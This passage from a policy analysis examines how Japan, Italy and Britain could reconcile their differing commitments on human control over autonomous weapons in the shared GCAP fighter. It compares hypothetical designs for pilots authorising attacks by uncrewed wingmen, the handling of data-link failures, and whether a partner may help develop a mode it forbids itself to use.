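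National reviews could also change the shared aircraft. Each government has to judge the fighter and its weapons for itself, and if it found a problem early, it could request a new requirement. If Japanese lawyers concluded in 2027 that pilots could not see enough evidence to judge a target, Japan could ask the Steering Committee for a better display. If they reached the same conclusion in 2034, Japan might have to restrict how its pilots used the aircraft, because redesigning the display would delay the aircraft for all three air forces. Reviewers also need information from the Agency and Edgewing, and a partner could withhold some of it on security grounds.

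Software settings would let the countries apply different rules on the same aircraft. Using the same program, Italy could require a person to confirm each radar target, while Britain could allow attacks on radars in a valley under a thirty-minute clearance. Edgewing would have to build both options, so the functions would be shared and only the settings would be national. It would remain unclear whether a government that pays for a mode but keeps it switched off has helped to develop it.

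How useful a setting is depends on who can change it. If pilots could turn off the confirmation in flight, the restriction would be weakest when they were under the most pressure. Requiring a code held by the defence ministry to change the setting would be safer, and a log of every change would let officials check whether a squadron had followed the rules. The partners would have to agree on these locks during the design, because a restriction that depends only on standing orders is easy to drop in a crisis.

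A government can also apply its commitment when it buys wingmen and missiles, without needing its partners' agreement. Japan could choose a wingman that attacks only targets its pilot has individually approved. If a Japanese pilot then used the shared fighter to authorise the wingman to attack any target in a valley, it would not be able to carry out the order. That protection would last only as long as Japan kept buying such wingmen, and it would not cover missiles fired from the fighter itself.

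## Five ways to authorise an attack, tested against the three commitments

No government has disclosed how a GCAP pilot will authorise attacks by uncrewed wingmen, and the partners may not have decided yet. The five designs below are hypothetical. In each, a pilot directs wingmen that hunt type A air-defence radars. The radar vehicles have crews, so the attacks are lethal.

1. **Release approval.** The pilot approves each missile launch just before it happens.
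2. **Named target.** The pilot picks one particular radar. The wingman chooses when to attack it and with which weapon.
3. **Pre-authorised engagement.** The pilot clears the wingman to attack any type A radar in one valley for thirty minutes. The wingman chooses among the radars it finds.
4. **Veto.** The wingman chooses a target, shows it to the pilot and attacks after ten seconds unless the pilot cancels.
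5. **Unlimited attack.** The wingman goes on selecting and attacking new targets without limits on type, area or time, and no human is able to intervene.

An air force could combine some of these methods, for example by adding a veto to a pre-authorised engagement. They don't form a neat scale from more human control to less, because a pilot with a veto may see every target but has set no limits, while a pilot who pre-authorises an engagement has set limits but may see no targets. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs made a related point in 2024, writing that states would find it difficult to classify weapons as prohibited or restricted by their degree of autonomy alone.

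The table takes the five designs as described and assumes an attack over open country with few civilians, by a pilot who has enough information to judge. "Unclear" means officials could reasonably disagree about a government's published wording. The Italian column mostly reflects the treaty Italy wants, because Italy has made no equivalent promise about its own weapons.

| Design | Japan | Italy | Britain |
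|---|---|---|---|
| Release approval | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Named target | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Pre-authorised engagement | Permitted | Unclear | Permitted |
| Veto | Unclear | Unclear | Permitted |
| Unlimited attack | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

### Where the three governments agree

Release approval is the easiest design to defend, and a government could object to it only if the pilot lacked the time or evidence to judge the targets.

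With a named target, the pilot still decides which radar to attack, but the wingman chooses the weapon, and that choice can change how many civilians die. Suppose the wingman carries a small missile and a large bomb, and a clinic stands 80 metres from the radar. The pilot might reasonably approve an attack with the missile but not with the bomb. A sensible design would therefore let the pilot set the largest weapon the wingman may use.

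The wingman must also find the same radar again when it arrives. If that radar has moved and another of the same type is nearby, a wingman that attacks the second radar has chosen its own target. United States policy draws a similar line, defining a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" (quoted by Watts in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*). A wingman that attacks only the radar its pilot named would fit that definition.

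All three governments rule out the unlimited attack. Naming a commander for the wingman would be a weak argument that such an attack satisfies the Japanese and Italian wording. Japan refers to a chain of "human command and control", and a commander who cannot reach the wingman has no control over it.

Some British officials have pushed to make human involvement optional, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. That change would let Britain permit an unlimited attack, but the table follows the published policy, which ministers have since reaffirmed.

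### How tight a pre-authorised engagement has to be

The wording of a pre-authorised engagement's limits matters more than its name. If the pilot knows that a valley contains only one type A radar, clearing the wingman to attack type A radars there for five minutes is almost the same as naming the target. Clearing it to attack any military vehicle in an entire country until the war ends is close to authorising an unlimited attack. Between these extremes, officials have to decide how large an area and how long a search they can accept.

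Japan and Britain both accept in principle that humans can set limits in advance. Italy probably does too, but its entry is unclear. An Italian official could still cite the country's 2024 sentence about a human keeping the final decision to apply force, and the pilot in the valley does not keep that decision.

The best argument for the design is that people often make better decisions before a crisis than during one. A patient can leave instructions about medical treatment while still well enough to think about it, and a pilot can study the valley before takeoff, when there are no missiles to avoid. Unlike the patient, however, the pilot is taking a risk on behalf of other people, who may drive through the valley later. That is a reason to keep clearances short and the areas they cover small, but not to reject every clearance.

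Even a careful pilot needs to know how many mistakes the software is likely to make in that area. Suppose it wrongly labels 2 per cent of civilian transmitters as type A radars. On average, it would produce 0.04 false targets in a remote valley with two civilian transmitters and 0.8 in a valley with forty. The pilot's clearance and the software would be the same, but the danger to civilians would be twenty times greater in the second valley. This supports Britain's view that the right amount of human involvement depends on the context. It also fits the view of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs that people can exercise an appropriate level of judgment over weapons only if the weapons' effects are predictable and reliable.

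Sari (2026) observes that armed forces have so far used autonomous targeting mainly against objects such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. He expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and surroundings. A good safety record at sea would therefore be weak evidence that a wingman could safely hunt vehicles in an inhabited valley.

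Governments would also need to find out what happened after the attacks. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. This is a serious problem for a policy based on context, because officials cannot tell whether the limits were too loose if they do not know whom earlier attacks killed.

### What happens when eight targets appear at once

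Suppose eight targets appear on the pilot's display when the formation is 60 km from the point where its wingmen must fire. If the formation closes that distance at 600 metres per second, the pilot has 100 seconds. Eight separate approvals leave an average of 12.5 seconds each:

*time per target = distance ÷ (closing speed × number of targets) = 60,000 ÷ (600 × 8) = 12.5 seconds*

In that time the pilot has to find the target on the display, look at the evidence, decide and press a button. A pre-authorised engagement needs only one approval for all eight targets, and the pilot could give it before the 100 seconds begin.

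The figures are only illustrative. A closing speed of 600 metres per second fits two aircraft flying towards each other at 300 metres per second each. A wingman flying towards a ground radar at 250 metres per second would take four minutes to cover the same distance, leaving 30 seconds per target. If the pilot in the faster case had to spend 40 of the 100 seconds avoiding a missile, only 7.5 seconds would remain for each target.

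An air force with many wingmen would find separate approvals inconvenient because doubling the number of targets halves the time to approve each one. The air force can then accept hurried decisions, attack fewer targets or make some decisions earlier. This pressure would exist even if every pilot were conscientious and every display worked perfectly.

It doesn't show that 12.5 seconds is too short. That might be enough for an experienced pilot looking at a clear image of a radar in an empty field, and far too little for an ambiguous signal near a town. Only trials could settle how many wrong labels pilots catch in a given time.

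It also does not show that a pilot exercises better judgment in a pre-authorised engagement. One approval saves time because the pilot no longer decides on each of the eight targets separately. A pilot who studied the valley for the full 100 seconds would still not see the lorry that later parks beside the fourth radar.

Other changes could give the pilot more time without giving the wingman more authority. If sensors found the targets at 120 km, the pilot would have 25 seconds for each. A second crew member or a commander on the ground could share the work, and software could present the clearest evidence first. The Ministry of Defence wrote in 2022 that weapons can often be fast and accurate "without the requirement to delegate problematic levels of discretion or judgement to the AI".

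Finally, an attack without a human check is not lawful just because time is short. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets. If an enemy missile leaves only two seconds to react, a longer check is not feasible. But if the pilot is short of time only because the air force assigned one person eight targets, lawyers could reasonably ask why it didn't assign more people or attack fewer targets.

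### When silence counts as approval

A veto leaves the pilot with as many targets to check as release approval does, but the wingmen attack any target the pilot doesn't get to. Suppose a proper check takes 20 seconds, so the pilot can examine five of the eight targets in the 100 seconds. The wingmen would not attack the other three under release approval, but under a veto they would attack all three without anyone having looked at them.

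The countdown can make this worse. If the wingmen present all eight targets at once and each countdown lasts ten seconds, the pilot has an average of 1.25 seconds per target. A better design would show the targets and run their countdowns one at a time, but this would take 80 seconds and still allow only ten seconds per target.

Japan's position on the veto is unclear because the wingman cannot detect why the pilot stayed silent. One pilot may have studied the target and decided not to cancel, which is human judgment. Another may have been fighting an enemy aircraft and never seen the message. If Japan requires only that people are not completely absent, both attacks are acceptable. If it requires an appropriate level of judgment in each attack, the second pilot's silence is not enough.

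Engineers could try to fix the veto by making the pilot press a button to confirm having looked at the target. The wingman would then have to wait for the button, which would turn the veto into a form of release approval. It is therefore hard to require proof of the pilot's judgment without losing the speed that makes a veto attractive.

Italy described a human who makes the final decision on whether to apply force. A pilot with a veto who watches the target and deliberately lets the attack go ahead has arguably made that decision, but a distracted pilot has not. A veto does meet Italy's wish for operators who can intervene, as long as the pilot has a realistic chance to use it.

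Britain's position is easier to establish because its 2022 policy names real-time human supervision as one form of involvement. Not every veto would be acceptable, however, because the Ministry of Defence also requires the designated duty holder, the person who accepts responsibility for a system, to be satisfied that they can exercise control "commensurate with the various risks". A duty holder would find it difficult to be satisfied of that if each pilot had little more than a second to stop an attack near a town.

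A veto is easier to justify when a wingman is protecting its fighter. Axios' *British robo-wingmen are "very much today's business"* (2026) reports that defence minister Luke Pollard said Britain's Storm Fighter would act as both a "guardian angel" and an "attack dog". A wingman defending its fighter might need to shoot down an incoming missile before a pilot could approve the shot, and a missile has no crew. An air force could rely on a veto for that task and still require release approval when the same aircraft attacks vehicles.

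Combining a pre-authorised engagement with a veto would be better than using either alone. The pilot would set the target type, area and time in advance and could still stop a particular attack. Japan would have less reason to object, because those limits would restrict the damage if a distracted pilot missed the veto countdown. The combination would probably also be more acceptable to Italy, although it would not satisfy an official who insisted on a human decision about each target.

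### When the wingman loses contact

Suppose the data link fails five minutes into the thirty-minute clearance. The wingman may still attack only type A radars in the valley, so this is not an unlimited attack. But for the remaining 25 minutes, as in an unlimited attack, nobody can cancel an attack, correct a wrong label or send the wingman new information if the situation changes.

The pilot's earlier judgment also becomes less reliable with time. A lorry driving at 54 km/h travels more than 22 km in 25 minutes, so the valley the pilot studied may contain different traffic by then. Friendly soldiers could arrive, or the enemy could surrender. A human would consider such changes, but the wingman would have only the data from its own sensors.

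The limits may fail at the same time as the communications link, because an enemy who jams communications may also jam satellite navigation. A wingman flying at 250 metres per second can cover 375 km in 25 minutes, and if it can no longer determine its exact position, the boundary of the valley offers less protection. Britain's Ministry of Defence requires project teams to consider cascaded failures of this kind, in which one fault leads to others across connected systems.

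Having the wingman hold its fire and fly home is the easiest option to defend under all three policies. An enemy could then stop the wingman's attacks by jamming the link, but that matters less if the crewed fighter can still fire its own missiles or another aircraft can restore the link.

If the wingman instead continued until its clearance expired, the three governments might react differently.

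- **Japan** could point to the thirty-minute limit, because it names self-deactivation as a way to restrict a weapon. But Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also values human involvement as a means to prevent or correct malfunctions and "out-of-control behavior", and it lists loss of control among the causes of unintended attacks. The design is therefore unclear.
- **Italy** would probably object most, since it wants fail-safe mechanisms and operators who can intervene during crucial functions.
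- **Britain** is the most likely to accept it, because its policy treats limits set in advance as a form of control and its directive allows some systems to keep operating after a failure. It would still have to consider whether civilians were nearby.

Japan's Ministry of Defense lists Japan and Britain as supporters of the US-launched Political Declaration on military AI, and Italy has also endorsed it. The declaration calls for safeguards against unintended behaviour, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system. After a link failure, nobody can send the wingman a command to deactivate, so any safeguard has to be on board. A timer would meet part of the need, but it would not detect that the software had started misidentifying civilian radars as military ones.

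A reasonable compromise would be stricter limits that apply only after a link failure. For example, they might allow the wingman one more attack, within two minutes and only against a radar the pilot had already seen. The pilot should choose these limits when giving the clearance. Otherwise, the engineer who wrote the default setting would in effect decide whether the wingman may go on attacking.

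If the wingman continued after the thirty minutes expired, the pilot's limits would no longer apply. The design would then allow a fully unlimited attack, which all three governments rule out.

### Whether Japan may help build a mode it never uses

Software settings could let each country choose its own mode from a common design. That would be enough if the commitments applied only to how countries use weapons, but Japan's commitment also covers development.

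The argument against relying on settings is that Japan helps pay for and design the shared aircraft, so it will have helped to develop any unlimited attack mode in the software, even if no Japanese pilot can switch it on. A country that had promised not to develop chemical weapons would break its promise by developing one, even if it locked the weapon away. By the same reasoning, a locked mode might break Japan's commitment before the first aircraft entered service.

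This argument applies only to modes that Japan excludes. Japan could help develop pre-authorised engagement with reasonable limits and still keep its promise, even if Italy decided not to use it. Britain also opposes creating weapons that operate without meaningful human involvement, so none of the partners could currently openly request an unlimited attack mode without departing from its published position.

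A more realistic danger is that Edgewing's engineers create such a mode by accident. Suppose the message that clears a wingman to attack has fields for the type of target, the boundary, the expiry time and what to do if the link fails. If an officer can enter "any target", draw a boundary around a continent, leave the expiry time blank and select "continue" if the link fails, the pre-authorised engagement becomes an unlimited attack.

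Japan could reduce this danger by asking for fixed upper limits in the shared software. For example, the software could prevent the fighter from sending a clearance without an expiry time. The limits would also bind Britain, but it would have little reason to object if they only excluded clearances its own policy already forbids. The partners would find it harder to agree on a limit of ten minutes than on requiring a limit.

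The argument also depends on what it means to develop a weapon that "operates" without human involvement. A lawyer could say that a mode nobody switches on never operates. But the chair of the Geneva talks judged weapons by what they can do, and officials could apply the same test here. Japan's Ministry of Defense has its reviewers examine a system's "planned functions and envisioned modes of use", so they would have reason to question a dangerous function even if the project office said nobody planned to use it.

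According to the British Ministry of Defence, whether an AI system complies with British policy depends on how the system does something, not on what it does. The ministry also prefers exploring ambitious ideas to rejecting them at the design stage. A British official might therefore focus on who could unlock the locked mode and under what conditions, while a Japanese official might ask why Edgewing had written it at all.

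It is also unclear which part of the system counts as the weapon. The software that chooses and attacks targets may be in a wingman that Britain develops alone. The shared fighter might contribute only a radio message, and a wingman could make an unlimited attack without receiving any message after launch. Japan would bear much less responsibility in that case than if Edgewing had written the software that selects the targets.

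### Two replies to the argument

Japan could reply that another partner should write the disputed mode alone. Britain could pay for its own software, through the GCAP Agency or outside it. The UK government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen armed forces* supports this separation by calling the uncrewed wingman programme "national". But *The Defence Investment Plan*, also from the UK government, places investment in the same kind of aircraft within the Royal Air Force's "GCAP aircraft system", which makes it harder to treat the wingmen as unrelated to the joint project.

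Separate payment would not settle the matter if the mode needed shared parts. Edgewing might have to add a special message to the fighter, test it and approve the result, with Japanese engineers taking part. A useful test would be whether the partners would have built the shared part in the same way if nobody had wanted the disputed mode. An ordinary radio passes that test because pilots need it anyway, but a message ordering wingmen to attack anything without limit fails it.

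The reply is therefore good if Britain writes the mode for its own wingman and uses only general-purpose parts of the fighter, but poor if the shared software contains most of the mode and Britain adds just the last few lines of code. Officials could more easily tell which is the case if Edgewing recorded who had requested and paid for each function.

A mode that a human has to switch on could still count as completely without human involvement. Japan begins its description of autonomous weapons with systems that act "once activated". If activation were enough involvement, almost no weapon could fall into the category that Japan wants states to ban. Requiring a minister to approve the mode and a commander to enter a code would be a real safeguard against accidental use, but it is a weak defence of the mode itself.

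The reply is stronger if the person who activates the mode also limits what the wingman may attack, where and for how long. That person has then made a judgment about the attack, not only about whether to activate the mode. But a mode with those limits is a pre-authorised engagement, which Japan already permits, and the reply does not justify an attack without them.

### Whether the strictest partner sets the limit

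If the strictest of the three governments had a firm ban on developing something and was willing to defend it, that ban would decide what Edgewing may build, though not every strict rule would have this effect. The ban would bind the whole programme because all three governments are paying for one aircraft, and none can pay for something it has forbidden itself to develop.

A rule that pilots must approve each weapon release would only require adding a setting, which the other air forces could leave off. An off switch would not satisfy a rule against developing a function, because the function would still have been developed.

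It is also hard to say which government is strictest. Japan has made the clearest promise about development. Of the two national commitments, only Britain's goes beyond lethal force. Italy has come closest to asking for a human decision on each selected target. Combining the strictest part of each policy would produce a rule that none of the three governments has adopted.

A partner with a stricter policy may not have more influence. Japan may interpret its commitment narrowly rather than delay the project. A strict government sets the limit only if it keeps its policy and insists on it during negotiations.

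Policies can also change with governments. Britain had three defence secretaries and two prime ministers during the summer of 2026, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). A design based on the partners' present positions may have to last for decades, which is another reason to put agreed limits into the requirements, where one country would find them harder to change alone.

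Experience with military coalitions suggests that allies can work together without the strictest partner deciding for everyone. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes how the United States, Britain and NATO use different formulas for human judgment and control, though they work from the same body of law. But coalition members can each bring their own weapons to an operation, whereas the GCAP partners have to agree on a shared aircraft, so the comparison is more relevant to using weapons than to developing them.

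Different settings could still cause trouble when the air forces fly together. Suppose an Italian fighter leads a formation that includes British wingmen, and the British pilot has to turn back. If the Italian fighter can approve only individual targets, the wingmen can no longer receive clearance for a whole valley. They would have to follow the stricter Italian procedure or wait for another British pilot. The strictest partner's rules would then limit that mission, though not the design of the aircraft.

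Separate software would make such problems more likely. A 2025 commentary from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation warned that allies who develop military AI separately risk building systems that cannot work together. This is a reason for GCAP to adopt a common set of messages, including one that tells a foreign wingman which kinds of approval the pilot is allowed to give. Without that message, a wingman might treat an Italian pilot's interest in a radar as permission to attack it.
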